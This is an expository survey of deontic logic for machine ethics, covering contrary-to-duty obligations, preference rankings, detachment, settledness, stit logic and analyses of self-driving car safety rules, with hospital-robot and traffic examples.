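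Software that stores speeds to a fixed number of digits distinguishes only finitely many speeds, so the infinite sequence is rarely a practical problem. Cycles, however, can occur with only three worlds. Three managers voting on delivery plans may prefer, by majority, plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, so that no plan is best. Parent reports a proposal to treat all the plans in such a cycle as equally good, which lets the machine choose between them instead of obliging it to do everything.

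Whether a best world exists also depends on what "best" means. An optimal A-world is at least as good as every A-world, while a maximal one is only not worse than any other. The two definitions can differ when some worlds are not comparable. Imagine a hospital robot that has time for one delivery, in a hospital that has never decided which of two wards matters more:

| World | What the robot does | Comparison |
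| --- | --- | --- |
| a | serves ward 1 on time | better than b |
| b | serves ward 1 late | worse than a |
| c | serves ward 2 on time | not comparable with a or b |

Worlds a and c are maximal, so the robot ought to deliver on time and may choose the ward. No world is optimal, because neither a nor c is at least as good as the other. So if "best" means optimal, everything is again obligatory, including unlocking the drugs cabinet. Under Lewis's definition, the robot ought to serve ward 1 and also ought to serve ward 2. These duties conflict, but they do not make everything else obligatory. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) confirmed with a theorem prover that such a conflict implies every other obligation when "best" means maximal, and found a counterexample to that inference under Lewis's definition.

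Maximality seems the safest choice for a ranking with gaps, but it can violate rational monotony, which says that a permitted condition cannot cancel another obligation. Suppose ward 1 does not get its medicine on time. This is permitted because it is true in c, where the robot serves the other ward. The remaining worlds, b and c, are both maximal because neither is better than the other. The delivery is late in b, so the robot no longer has a duty to avoid a late delivery. If the hospital decides that the wards matter equally, c becomes better than b and the duty returns.

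The next table, based on results in Parent's survey, shows how much depends on the definition:

| Properties of the ranking | "Best" means maximal | "Best" means optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | E | E |
| every possible condition has a best world | F | F |
| smooth | F with CM | F with CM |
| smooth and transitive | F with CM | G |
| smooth and transitive, with all worlds comparable | G | G |

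If "best" means maximal, requiring the ranking to be transitive adds no new inferences unless all worlds are also comparable. Spohn's *An analysis of Hansson's dyadic deontic logic* (1975) supplied axioms for the strongest of Hansson's systems and argued that the system didn't need comparability. Parent points out that this is right only because Spohn defined "best" as optimal. When the ranking is transitive, all worlds are comparable, and every possible condition has a best world, both definitions give the same results as Lewis's.

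Transitivity is a strong requirement for a machine that relies on measurements. A car's sensors may not distinguish a gap of 100 cm from one of 101 cm, or 101 cm from 102 cm, so the car treats each pair as equally good. But it can distinguish 100 cm from 150 cm. Parent and Benzmüller discuss a weaker condition, the interval order, that allows for such thresholds. The resulting logic is weaker than G, but it still includes the principle that any obligation that holds given "A or B" either holds given A or holds given B.

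### Adding to the condition

In the four-world model of Chisholm's example, Ot is true because Jones tells his neighbours in the best world. But O(t/¬g) is false, because in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them. So O(B/A) does not imply O(B/A ∧ C). Adding C can exclude all the best A-worlds, and B may be false in the best A-worlds that remain. Logicians call the inference from O(B/A) to O(B/A ∧ C) strengthening of the antecedent. If it were valid, Ot would imply O(t/¬g), and Chisholm's sentences would conflict again. The solution also requires factual detachment to be invalid, because it would let us derive O¬t from O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g.

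Strengthening must fail for the same reason if rules are to have exceptions. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses John Horty's example from table manners. You ought not to eat with your fingers (O¬f), and you ought to put your napkin on your lap (On). But if somebody serves you asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers (O(f/a)). With strengthening, the first rule would imply O(¬f/a), which contradicts the third rule under D*. No general rule could then have an exception that required the opposite.

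The three rules are consistent in all of Åqvist's systems, but they have an unwelcome consequence:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O¬f | premise |
| 2 | O(f/a) | premise |
| 3 | O(a → f) | line 2 and Sh |
| 4 | O¬a | lines 1 and 3, COK and Nec |

Line 4 means that nobody should serve you asparagus, simply because asparagus is an exception to the rule. In G, even an exception that only permits something has this effect. If the regulations forbid fences at holiday cottages but allow them at cottages by the sea, G implies that cottages ought not to be by the sea. The ranking puts worlds where the exception applies below the best worlds, just as it does with worlds where a rule is breached.

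The systems also fail to derive that you ought to put your napkin on your lap when you eat asparagus, which most people would take for granted. The exception for asparagus concerns only the use of fingers, but O(n/a) still does not follow from the three rules. Rational monotony would provide it if asparagus were permitted, but line 4 rules that out. The same problem arises when a rule is broken. If a car must keep to the speed limit and must have its lights on at night, G does not imply that it must have its lights on while speeding at night.

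People want strengthening by default, meaning that a rule applies in more specific situations unless something cancels it. Horty doubted that a ranking of worlds could provide this. In *Dyadic Obligations*, Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2022) accept that E provides only a minimal account of exceptions, and they favour adding a second ranking that orders worlds by how normal they are.

### Where does the ranking come from?

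Most papers in this field take the ranking of worlds as given, but an engineer has to supply one. Two yes-or-no facts give four worlds, which can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed and every two worlds must be comparable. Three facts give eight worlds and 545,835 rankings. Twenty facts give over a million worlds to rank.

The rules may settle only part of the ranking. Of the 75 rankings for Chisholm's example, five make his three rules true. All five place w1 first and w3 above w4, but they differ on where to place w2, in which Jones goes without telling anyone. Suppose the delivery robot is in Jones's position and its speaker is broken, so it cannot announce a delivery. In one of the five rankings it should still go, in another either choice is fine, and in the other three it should stay where it is. The first table above shows the ranking in which it should go. That may well be the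 sensible answer for medicine, but whoever drew up the ranking chose it, since the rules allow all three answers.

An engineer can avoid choosing a ranking by writing down only the conditional formulas. A theorem prover then works out what is true in every ranking that satisfies them. Ciabattoni and colleagues show that testing whether a formula is valid in E has the same computational complexity as in ordinary propositional logic, so this need not be slow by the standards of logic. But the conclusions are weak. The prover gives no answer for the broken speaker, and it can't derive the speeding car's duty to use its lights unless somebody adds that duty as a separate formula. Covering each of ten independent rules under every combination of breaches of the other nine could take up to 5,120 formulas.

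The other approach is to write down the rules and compute the ranking from them. In Parent's 2026 paper, one world is at least as good as another if every rule broken in the first is also broken in the second. Applied to Chisholm's example, this gives:

| World | Rules broken |
| --- | --- |
| w1: goes and tells | none |
| w2: goes without telling | O(t/g) |
| w3: stays without telling | Og |
| w4: stays and tells | Og and O(¬t/¬g) |

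World w1 is still the best, and w3 is still better than w4, so all three rules are true. Worlds w2 and w3 are not comparable, since each breaks a rule that the other respects. Under Lewis's definition, which Parent follows here, the robot with the broken speaker therefore has two conflicting duties, one to go and one to stay. If "best" means maximal, the robot may do either. The speeding car has a duty to use its lights under both definitions, because speeding with them off breaks the same rule as speeding with them on, plus another.

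Exceptions need an extra provision, because if eating asparagus with your fingers broke the general rule, asparagus would again be something to avoid. Parent therefore does not count a rule as broken where a more specific rule overrides it. To override a general rule, the specific rule must make a conflicting demand under a narrower condition, and it must still be possible to obey the general rule under that condition. The asparagus rule is an exception because you can eat asparagus with a fork. If Smith kills Jones, however, he cannot also obey the ban on killing, so "kill gently" is a rule for what to do after a breach, and the ban remains in force.

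This makes asparagus eaten with the fingers as good as a meal without asparagus eaten with a fork. One of the best worlds now involves eating with your fingers, so the general rule O¬f would no longer be true. Parent solves this with the second ranking, by normality. The designer adds a statement such as "normally there is no asparagus". To evaluate O¬f, we compare only the most normal worlds where you eat with your fingers and the most normal ones where you don't. Neither group contains asparagus, so O¬f is true. When there is asparagus, the napkin rule still applies but the ban on fingers does not, and nobody has a duty to avoid asparagus. If the designer had listed only the ban on fingers, it would have applied to asparagus too, until somebody added the exception.

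If general rules depend on what is normal, designers must write and maintain a second list that states what is normal, in addition to the list of what is right. For example, a hospital might have to record that corridors are normally clear and that fire doors are normally shut before its robot's general rules give the intended results.

Even if a ranking is correct, a world's rank alone doesn't show whether someone there has broken one serious rule or several minor ones, or which fine is due. The formulas also omit some differences between rules. In all of Åqvist's systems, one obligation to deliver the medicine and log the delivery attempt is equivalent to two obligations, one to deliver it and one to log the attempt. As written rules, they can have different effects when the robot fails to deliver. If there were two rules, it still ought to log the attempt. If there was only one, the robot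 has already broken it, and on Parent's way of comparing worlds, logging the attempt makes nothing better. An engineer who starts from the formulas can't tell whether the hospital meant one rule or two.

A single ranking also merges standards from different sources, such as hygiene rules, traffic rules for corridors and patients' wishes. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) uses a separate ranking for each standard and allows the standards to be ordered by priority. This shows which standard an obligation comes from, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh hygiene against speed when the robot cannot satisfy both.

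## When does a conditional obligation tell an agent what to do now?

A robot cannot act on O(¬t/¬g) as it stands. The formula means that, given that the robot does not go to the ward, it ought not to announce a delivery. When the moment comes to send the message or not, the robot needs Ot or O¬t with no condition attached. Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one detachment, and it has two forms:

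| Inference | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual detachment | O(B/A) and A | OB |
| Deontic detachment | O(B/A) and OA | OB |

Factual detachment and deontic detachment each seem reasonable on their own. Factual detachment lets us infer that a borrower owes the fine because the book is late. Deontic detachment lets us infer that someone who ought to visit, and ought to call ahead if they visit, ought to call ahead. Using both without restrictions brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Og and O(t/g) give Ot by deontic detachment, while ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) give O¬t by factual detachment.

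Åqvist's systems accept deontic detachment but not factual detachment. Axiom Sh turns O(t/g) into O(g → t), and COK then lets us derive Ot from Og. The rule written for a robot that has stayed in its dock therefore never takes effect, and the robot's only unconditional instruction about the message is to announce a delivery it isn't making.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that van Eck described this as a dilemma in 1982. We can't take a conditional obligation seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one, so this step, called detachment, should be possible. But if detachment is always possible, consistent rules become inconsistent. Either form is easy to program, so ease of programming doesn't resolve the dilemma. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) expresses both in answer set programming, where a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit a list of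 rules. The designer still has to decide when a condition counts as met.

### True or settled?

The simplest answer is that a conditional obligation applies when its condition is true. On one version of this view, the rule about staying at home means "if Jones were not to go, it would be obligatory that he not tell them". Since he doesn't go, O¬t follows. Deontic detachment fails for conditionals of this kind, so Ot does not follow and there is no contradiction.

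Suppose the robot could leave for the ward at any time until ten o'clock, but never will. At nine, it is already true that the robot does not go, so under the rule it ought not to announce anything. Yet at nine it ought still to go, and to announce that it is on its way. Decew made this objection in 1981, using the example of a promise. As long as I can still keep my promise, I ought to keep it, and if I keep it I should not apologise. Decew, like Greenspan in 1975, holds that we may detach the obligation only once the condition is settled, or unalterable. In practice, the robot also cannot look up at nine whether it will go by ten, because it is still deciding that.

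### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones built settledness into a logic in 1997 and revised it in 2002, 2013 and 2022. *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (Gabbay and Schlechta, 2010) sets out its semantics. Each world has a set of worlds called its potential versions, which are the ways things could be if the agents concerned had decided differently. Its actual versions are the potential versions that remain open given, among other things, what those agents have decided. The formula □ₐA means that A is true in all the actual versions, so A is settled, and ◇ₐA means that A is true in at least one.

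There is no ranking of worlds. Instead, a function called ob takes any set of worlds, or context, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. This gives two unconditional operators:

- OₐB, "it is actually obligatory that B", is true when ob makes B obligatory in the set of actual versions and B is false in at least one of them.
- OᵢB, "it is ideally obligatory that B", has the same definition with potential versions in place of actual ones.

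Factual detachment then holds in a restricted form. We may infer OₐB from O(B/A) if A is settled and both B and ¬B are still open. We may likewise infer OᵢB from O(B/A) if A holds in all the potential versions and both B and ¬B are open there.

Suppose that at nine the robot decides to stay in its dock, although it could still go. The potential versions of this situation include all four combinations of going or not going and telling or not telling, but the robot stays in all the actual versions. Since ¬g is settled and whether the robot sends the message is still open, Oₐ¬t follows, so the robot's actual obligation is not to send it. Oᵢ(g ∧ t) also follows, so ideally the robot goes and announces the delivery. The two obligations have different operators, so they neither contradict each other nor combine into the pragmatic oddity. The formula Oᵢg ∧ ¬g expresses the violation.

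Requiring that B could be false has the odd effect that a robot whose software blocks it from opening the drugs cabinet has no actual obligation to leave the cabinet shut. Gabbay and Schlechta wonder about a similar case, whether someone who is unable to kill their grandmother is no longer obliged not to. The missing obligation is harmless while the block works, but an engineer cannot get a full list of the robot's duties from its actual obligations alone.

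The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious objection, about whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action. An agent cannot follow both, since nobody can apologise and also keep a promise without apologising. If neither kind guides action, the logic gives no guidance, and if only ideal obligations do, the purpose of actual ones is unclear. That leaves actual obligations, but these depend on what the agent has decided. Someone who decides on Monday to break a promise due on Friday immediately loses the actual obligation to keep it, although they could still change their mind. Likewise, if the robot's planner drops a delivery to save battery power, the robot has no actual duty to deliver. The ideal obligation remains, but the component that selects actions ignores it.

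A designer could avoid this by never letting the robot's own plans count as settled. Going would then stay among the actual versions until ten, and the robot would actually be obliged to go until that time. But a messaging program that cannot steer the robot has to treat the robot's decision as settled, and should send nothing. What is settled therefore depends on which agent has the obligation, but the logic assigns each world only one set of actual versions for all agents.

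### A student who cannot get an A

Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen, a mathematician at the University of Hawaiʻi, has found a problem that no choice of actual versions will cure, because it lies in the conditions on ob. In April 2026, Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derived an absurd result for the most recent version of the logic from three of them:

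- 5(b): only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
- 5(e): whatever is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- 5(f): whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that joins them.

James is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F, from best to worst. The argument's only assumptions are that an A is obligatory if his grade is A or B, and that a C is obligatory if his grade is C or D.

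| Step | Given that the grade is | It ought to be | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A or B | A | assumption |
| 2 | C or D | C | assumption |
| 3 | A or B | A or C | step 1 and 5(b), since C is outside the context |
| 4 | C or D | A or C | step 2 and 5(b), since A is outside the context |
| 5 | A, B, C or D | A or C | steps 3 and 4, 5(f) |
| 6 | B, C or D | A or C | step 5 and 5(e), since C is still possible |
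| 7 | B, C or D | C | step 6 and 5(b) |

So if James cannot get an A but can still get a B, he ought to get a C.

Step 5 is harmless because an A satisfies it. The mistake comes at step 6. "A or C" was a reasonable requirement only because of the A, but 5(e) keeps it in force after the A is gone. This is like a rule that anyone who fails to mail a letter ought to burn it.

In Hansson's semantics, step 5 is true and step 6 is false, because the best grade among B, C and D is a B. Rational monotony also lets obligations still hold in narrower contexts, but only if at least one of the best worlds remains. Condition 5(e) requires only that some world remain where the obligation is fulfilled, however bad that world is.

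A decision system would make the same mistake with ordinary priorities. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver a medicine at once, within the hour, tomorrow or never. Under its rules, it ought to deliver at once if the choice is between at once and within the hour, and tomorrow if the choice is between tomorrow and never. Then a lift breaks down, making immediate delivery impossible. The prover derives an actual obligation to deliver tomorrow, and a robot that acts on it leaves the patient without medicine overnight.

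The engineer might add that delivery within the hour takes precedence over both delivery tomorrow and no delivery. By 5(f), the robot then also ought to deliver within the hour, but the obligation to deliver tomorrow remains. Later versions of the logic combine two obligations only if it is possible to fulfil both, so this conflict does not produce a contradiction. When the patient gets the delivery could depend on which obligation the prover finds first.

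### One forbidden world

Earlier versions of the logic have worse consequences. In 1996, Kjos-Hanssen gave a counterexample showing that 5(e) could conflict with the other conditions (*Models of the Chisholm set*, 2016). Carmo and Jones attributed the conflict to 5(c), under which any two obligations in a context combine, and weakened that condition. But Kjos-Hanssen then found an argument that uses 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) instead of 5(c) (*A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, 2020). Condition 5(d) turns an obligation in a narrow context into a conditional one in a wider context.

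Let g stand for "the robot goes" and u for "the robot unlocks the drugs cabinet", and suppose all four combinations are possible. The robot ought to go.

1. By 5(e), it still ought to go in the narrower context "g or not u".
2. By 5(d), it ought to be, without any condition, that if "g or not u" is true, then g is true. This is equivalent to "g or u".
3. By 5(e) again, "g or u" remains obligatory given that the robot does not go.
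4. By 5(b), "g or u" then amounts to u.

So a robot that fails to deliver ought to unlock the drugs cabinet. The same argument with ¬u in place of u shows that it also ought not to unlock it. A single breach therefore causes deontic explosion in a logic meant to deal with breaches.

The 2013 version contains all three conditions. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) combines it with a language model that translates ethical arguments into formulas and a prover that checks them. Of the four logics the paper compares, the 2013 version had the shortest average solving time. But if an argument's premises include a broken duty, the prover may be able to derive both the argument's conclusion and its opposite.

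In the 1997 version, the explosion also rules out almost all models, because the original 5(c) combines u and ¬u into an obligation to do the impossible, which 5(a) forbids. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper classifies the remaining finite models into three kinds. In the first, nothing is obligatory in any context. In the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true throughout the context, so nobody can violate an obligation. In the third, there is a single forbidden world, and the only obligation that anyone can violate is the obligation to avoid it.

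None of these models can represent Chisholm's example, because the 1997 system cannot make even the first of its four sentences, "Jones ought to go", true. If Jones can go or stay, and tell his neighbours or not, there are two worlds where he stays at home. Both must be forbidden for the sentence to be true, but each model can have at most one forbidden world. Kjos-Hanssen checked the paper's mathematical claims in the proof assistant Lean, so the dispute can only be about which condition to give up.

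His 2020 paper suggests a repair. A function picks out the ideal worlds in each context, and whatever is true in all of them is obligatory. When the context narrows, the ideal worlds that remain are still the ideal ones, and the function picks less ideal worlds only if none remain. Given B, C or D, A is ruled out, so the function can pick B, as it should. This brings back something close to Hansson's ranking. Carmo and Jones had conjectured that settledness is the key to contrary-to-duty problems, whereas Prakken and Sergot thought a ranking was essential. After these results, the sensible course is to use settledness to fix the context and a ranking to determine what is best within it.

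### Obligations with dates

Time offers another way to say what is settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system that Daniel Rönnedal published in 2018, which attaches a date to each conditional obligation as well as to the events it concerns. The promise example becomes:

- On Monday, you ought to keep your promise on Friday.
- On Monday, given that you keep it on Friday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday.
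- On Monday, given that you do not keep it on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
- On Friday, you do not keep it.

Deontic detachment applies on Monday, so on Monday you ought not to apologise on Saturday. Factual detachment applies only when the condition concerns the past or present, or has become unavoidable for some other reason. This first happens on Friday, so from then on you ought to apologise on Saturday. These opposite obligations are never in force at the same time.

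In this system, deciding on Monday to break the promise doesn't change the agent's obligations, so the objection about shedding duties doesn't apply. The system also has only one kind of unconditional "ought". The encyclopedia counts this as an advantage over Carmo and Jones, because "ought" seems to have the same sense in "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologise".

Friday's inference also needs the premise that the rule about apologising is still in force on Friday, which does not follow from its being in force on Monday. A program that stored each rule with its original date and never renewed it would correctly record the broken promise but derive no obligation for Saturday.

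Adding dates does not resolve a conflict between obligations that apply at the same time, as in Prakken and Sergot's example of cottage regulations. Under these regulations, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. Suppose there is a dog. By factual detachment, there ought to be a sign. But the ban on dogs is still in force, so by deontic detachment there ought to be no sign. Putting the same date on every sentence leaves the contradiction in place, and different dates would misstate the regulations.

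The contradiction arises even without the sign. In Rönnedal's system, if it ought to be that "if A, then B", and A is a present fact, then it ought to be that B. Let both A and B be "there is a dog". The conditional is then a tautology and so obligatory. If there is a dog, it follows that there ought to be one, which contradicts the ban. The system can express that yesterday there ought to have been no dog today, or that there ought to be none tomorrow, but not that the dog now in the garden ought not to be there now. A monitor that compares each event with the obligations of the moment before could work within that limit, but a set of regulations that simply bans dogs could not.

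Carmo and Jones wanted their logic to cover timeless cases. If there is a dog in all the actual versions of the world but not in all the potential ones, the actual obligation is to have a sign, and the ideal obligation is to have neither a dog nor a sign. This is the right result, but the published conditions on ob also produce the unwanted obligations.

### What the agent believes

When a rule depends on what is true or settled, a machine can apply it only as far as it can tell what is true or settled. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, October 2026) presents a logic whose rules can refer to an agent's beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). The logic allows unrestricted factual detachment but does not include deontic detachment. The same act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and the agent then chooses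 the decision that minimises the total weight of violated rules.

In one example, an automated car hears an emergency vehicle behind it and ought to move right, but ought not to if there is a cyclist on its right. The car's sensors have not established whether a cyclist is there, so whether the ban applies depends on how it is worded. If the rule forbids moving right only when the car believes there is a cyclist, the ban does not apply, because the car has no belief either way. This wording also lets a car avoid the ban by not checking for cyclists. If the rule instead forbids moving right unless the car can rule out a cyclist, the ban applies.

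Suppose next that both rules refer to the facts, with a weight of 1 for failing to make way and 2 for moving right when a cyclist is there. The total weight of the violations is then:

| Decision | Cyclist there | No cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Stay in position | 1 | 1 |

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's approach, the agent compares worst cases, so the car stays where it is. If there is no cyclist, the car has needlessly broken the rule about emergency vehicles.

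They then reword both rules in terms of belief. The car ought to move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. With this wording, staying in position breaks no rule. They prove that when rules depend only on the agent's own beliefs, and those beliefs are accurate, the best decision given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts. If the rules meet the first condition, a program can efficiently translate the choice into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. They have yet to implement and test the translation.

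The rewording makes the two verdicts agree by changing what counts as a violation, but the ambulance still waits just as long behind the car. Inaccurate beliefs are more dangerous, because if the sensors wrongly rule out a cyclist, the reworded rules oblige the car to move right, and it can hit the cyclist without violating either rule. A manufacturer could use the belief-based rules to choose the car's actions, but an investigator would also need the original rules about the facts to identify what went wrong.

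This approach also prevents an agent from escaping a duty by deciding to break it. When the delivery robot can either go or stay, its program compares both options before treating either as decided. If each of Chisholm's rules has a weight of 1, going and announcing the delivery has a penalty of 0, staying silently in the dock has a penalty of 1, and staying there while announcing a delivery has a penalty of 2. The robot therefore goes, or stays silently in the dock if it cannot go. With more rules, somebody has to choose the weights carefully, because several minor violations can add up to a larger penalty than a serious one.

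## How can a logic say that an agent must act?

In most of the logics described so far, O applies to states of affairs, regardless of who brings them about. But many rules are about who does something, and some require an agent to leave a matter to somebody else.

### Someone else's child

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the second kind. Jane Doe is a stranger to you and your child. She ought not to bring it about that your child is disciplined, and she also ought not to bring it about that your child is not disciplined, because the decision is yours.

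Let d stand for "the child is disciplined". SDL has two ways to write Jane's duties, and both fail. The first, O¬d and O¬¬d, is contradictory under axiom D. The second, ¬Od and ¬O¬d, is consistent, but it means only that two duties are absent, which is also true of a parent who is free to decide either way.

The negation has to come between the obligation and the result, which requires an operator for action. Let [j stit: d] mean "Jane sees to it that d" ("stit" is short for "sees to it that"). Jane's duties are then O¬[j stit: d] and O¬[j stit: ¬d], and she fulfils both by doing nothing. Similarly, a hospital robot could have a duty not to raise a patient's dose and a duty not to prevent a doctor from raising it.

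For any proposition, Jane can see to it that the proposition is true, see to it that it is false, or do neither. Rules can permit any one of these, any two, or all three, so there are seven possible positions. Stig Kanger began the study of such positions in the 1950s. The list helps people interpret vague rules. For example, "The robot must not interfere with the fire doors" might mean that the robot may neither open nor shut them, or only that it may not hold them open.

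Some duties don't need the new operator. If the library required the borrower to see to it that the book is back, a borrower whose friend returned it on time would have violated the rule. Most libraries only need the book to be returned and to know whom to fine if it isn't.

### Moments, histories and choices

The formulas for Jane still use O, "it ought to be that". They rely on the proposal, called the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, that Jane ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that she does it. To test this proposal, we need a definition of "sees to it that".

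Stit logic, which Nuel Belnap and others developed, represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. The points of the tree are moments, and each complete path through it is a history, one way that things could turn out. At each moment, an agent chooses between actions. An action is the set of histories that remain possible if the agent takes it, and every history through the moment belongs to exactly one action. The agent can narrow down the future by choosing, but chance and other agents determine the rest.

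The formula [j stit: p] is true at a moment on a given history if p is true on every history in the action that Jane takes there. A stricter version, [j dstit: p], also requires that p be false on some other history through that moment. Under this version, Jane can deliberately see to it that a door is open, but not that the sun rises.

An example in Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* supports the proposal. When Albert does his best in a competition, the outcome has a value of 8 if he wins a medal and 5 if he doesn't. When he does only just enough, the value is 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins on the best history. But it is not true that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins, since even his best effort may fail. Instead, it ought to be that he sees to it that he does his best.

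### Whether to gamble

Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argues that the proposal is nevertheless mistaken. The standard counterexample is a bet:

| History | Action | Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | gamble | win | 10 |
| h2 | gamble | lose | 0 |
| h3 | refrain | keep the stake | 5 |

The best history is h1. The agent gambles on both h1 and h2, the other history in that action, so on h1 the agent sees to it that they gamble. It therefore ought to be that the agent sees to it that they gamble, which under the proposal means that the agent ought to gamble. This result doesn't depend on the odds, so it would hold even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

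The solution is to compare actions instead of single histories. Horty had proposed a rule for this in 1996, in *Agency and obligation*, adapting it from decision theory:

1. Group the histories by what the other agents do at the same moment. Each combination of their choices is called a state.
2. One action is at least as good as another if, in every state, each of its histories has at least as high a value as each history of the other action.
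3. An action dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. The optimal actions are those that no action dominates.
4. The agent ought to see to it that p, written ⊙[a stit: p], if every optimal action guarantees p.

Neither gambling nor refraining dominates the other, because gambling can yield 10 or 0, while refraining yields 5. Both are optimal, so the agent has no duty either way. If refraining yielded 10, it would dominate gambling, and the agent ought to refrain.

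Even if refraining were worth 9 and gamblers almost always lost, however, there would still be no duty. *Decisions in branching time* calls the decision theory behind the dominance rule relatively weak and defines stronger operators for decisions under risk and under ignorance.

The rule also doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a coin already lies under a cup, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain, for the same amounts. If the coin shows heads, a bet on heads is certain to be worth 10, so it dominates the other actions and the agent ought to make it. If the coin shows tails, the agent ought to bet on tails. Either way the agent ought to gamble, although they can't tell which bet to place.

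With several agents, individual duties can leave everyone worse off. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, describes a game where one player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides how many to give away:

| Number given away | Value if the other gives none | if the other gives one | if the other gives two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 |
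| One | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Keeping both shoes dominates, so each player ought to keep them, and each ends up with 2. If they had swapped a shoe, each would have 3. A rule that requires the swap has to be an obligation of the pair, whose actions are the two players' joint choices. Stit logic allows such group obligations, and traffic rules sometimes need them.

### Intel's rules for cars

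In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Horty's logic to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye, Intel's driving division, proposed RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of the six rules and judged the other two too vague. Those two require a car to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

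The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If h is such a collision and c is the car, the obvious translation is ⊙[c stit: ¬h]. Once the car can no longer avoid the collision, no action guarantees ¬h, so the formula becomes false and the obligation lapses. An earlier version of the work, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), describes the obligation as remaining in force, which does not fit the definition. The alternative is ⊙[c stit: ¬[c dstit: h]], under which the car must refrain from deliberately causing a collision. This obligation stays in force, but every action satisfies it when a collision is unavoidable. An engineer designing the controller may accept either formula, but an accident investigator would also need to look at earlier moments, when the car could still have stopped.

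Another rule is that cars give the right of way but do not take it. In the first translation, the car sees to it that either it doesn't proceed or all the others give way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, and the rule is still in force, it ought to see to it that all the others give way, which is beyond its control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this translation and require instead that whenever the car has not been granted the right of way, it does not proceed. But "if not granted, then not proceeding" is equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so by the same argument the sliding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also add an obligation for all the cars as a group to give somebody the right of way, since otherwise the cars could all comply by standing still.

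The 2020 and 2021 versions differ on the rule about changing lanes. In 2020 the rule was that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap, translated as an obligation. In 2021 it was that a car does not have to wait forever, translated as a permission. A very cautious car violates only the 2020 rule.

The main result is that RSS, on Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's reading, allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself, yet a car that suddenly crosses two lanes can startle one driver into hitting another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write [c dstit: a] for "the car facilitates the accident", and they take RSS to allow a car not to refrain from this. At any moment, each action either guarantees the accident or does not. A car refrains if it chooses an action that does not guarantee the accident when it could have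 chosen one that does. A car that deliberately fails to refrain has therefore chosen an action that guarantees the accident, and so facilitates it.

The derivation is valid, but the translation is questionable. Cutting across two lanes usually makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it, and this logic cannot express "makes more likely". Getting from "not responsible for preventing" to "permitted to cause" also takes a further step. RSS still has a gap, because none of the four translated rules forbids the manoeuvre unless it counts as a reckless cut-in.

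### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that tests whether a controller has a given obligation. It represents the controller as a finite diagram of states, with a weight on each transition. The value of a run combines these weights. If each weight is a time to collision, for example, the value can be the shortest time along the run. The program works in three steps:

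1. For each action the car could take now, it finds the highest and lowest values of the runs that begin with that action.
2. It discards every action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action.
3. It uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite system, to test whether all runs from the remaining actions satisfy the formula.

Stit logics are hard to automate in general, and this program accepts only a few forms of formula. Step 2 also differs from the dominance rule when an action's value depends on what other agents do. Suppose one action is worth 3 or 8 and a second is worth 4 or 9, depending on what another driver does. The second dominates the first because it is better in both states. But the ranges 3–8 and 4–9 overlap, so the program keeps both actions and may miss an obligation.

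In one test, a published controller for joining and leaving a highway had no obligation to avoid collisions in any state where a collision was possible, because another driver could always run into the car. The obligation failed even on the condition that no collision ever happens, although O(A/A), meaning that A is obligatory given A, is an axiom of Åqvist's systems. In the logic used for the test, the condition limits which histories we compare, but the chosen action must still guarantee the result on all its histories, including those where the condition is false.

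They then changed the model so that the other car normally avoids collisions and the controller can choose whether to yield. With a large weight on yielding, the controller was obliged not to collide at the next step. With a large weight on not yielding, it no longer had that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively. In another test, weights that favoured courteous cruising removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

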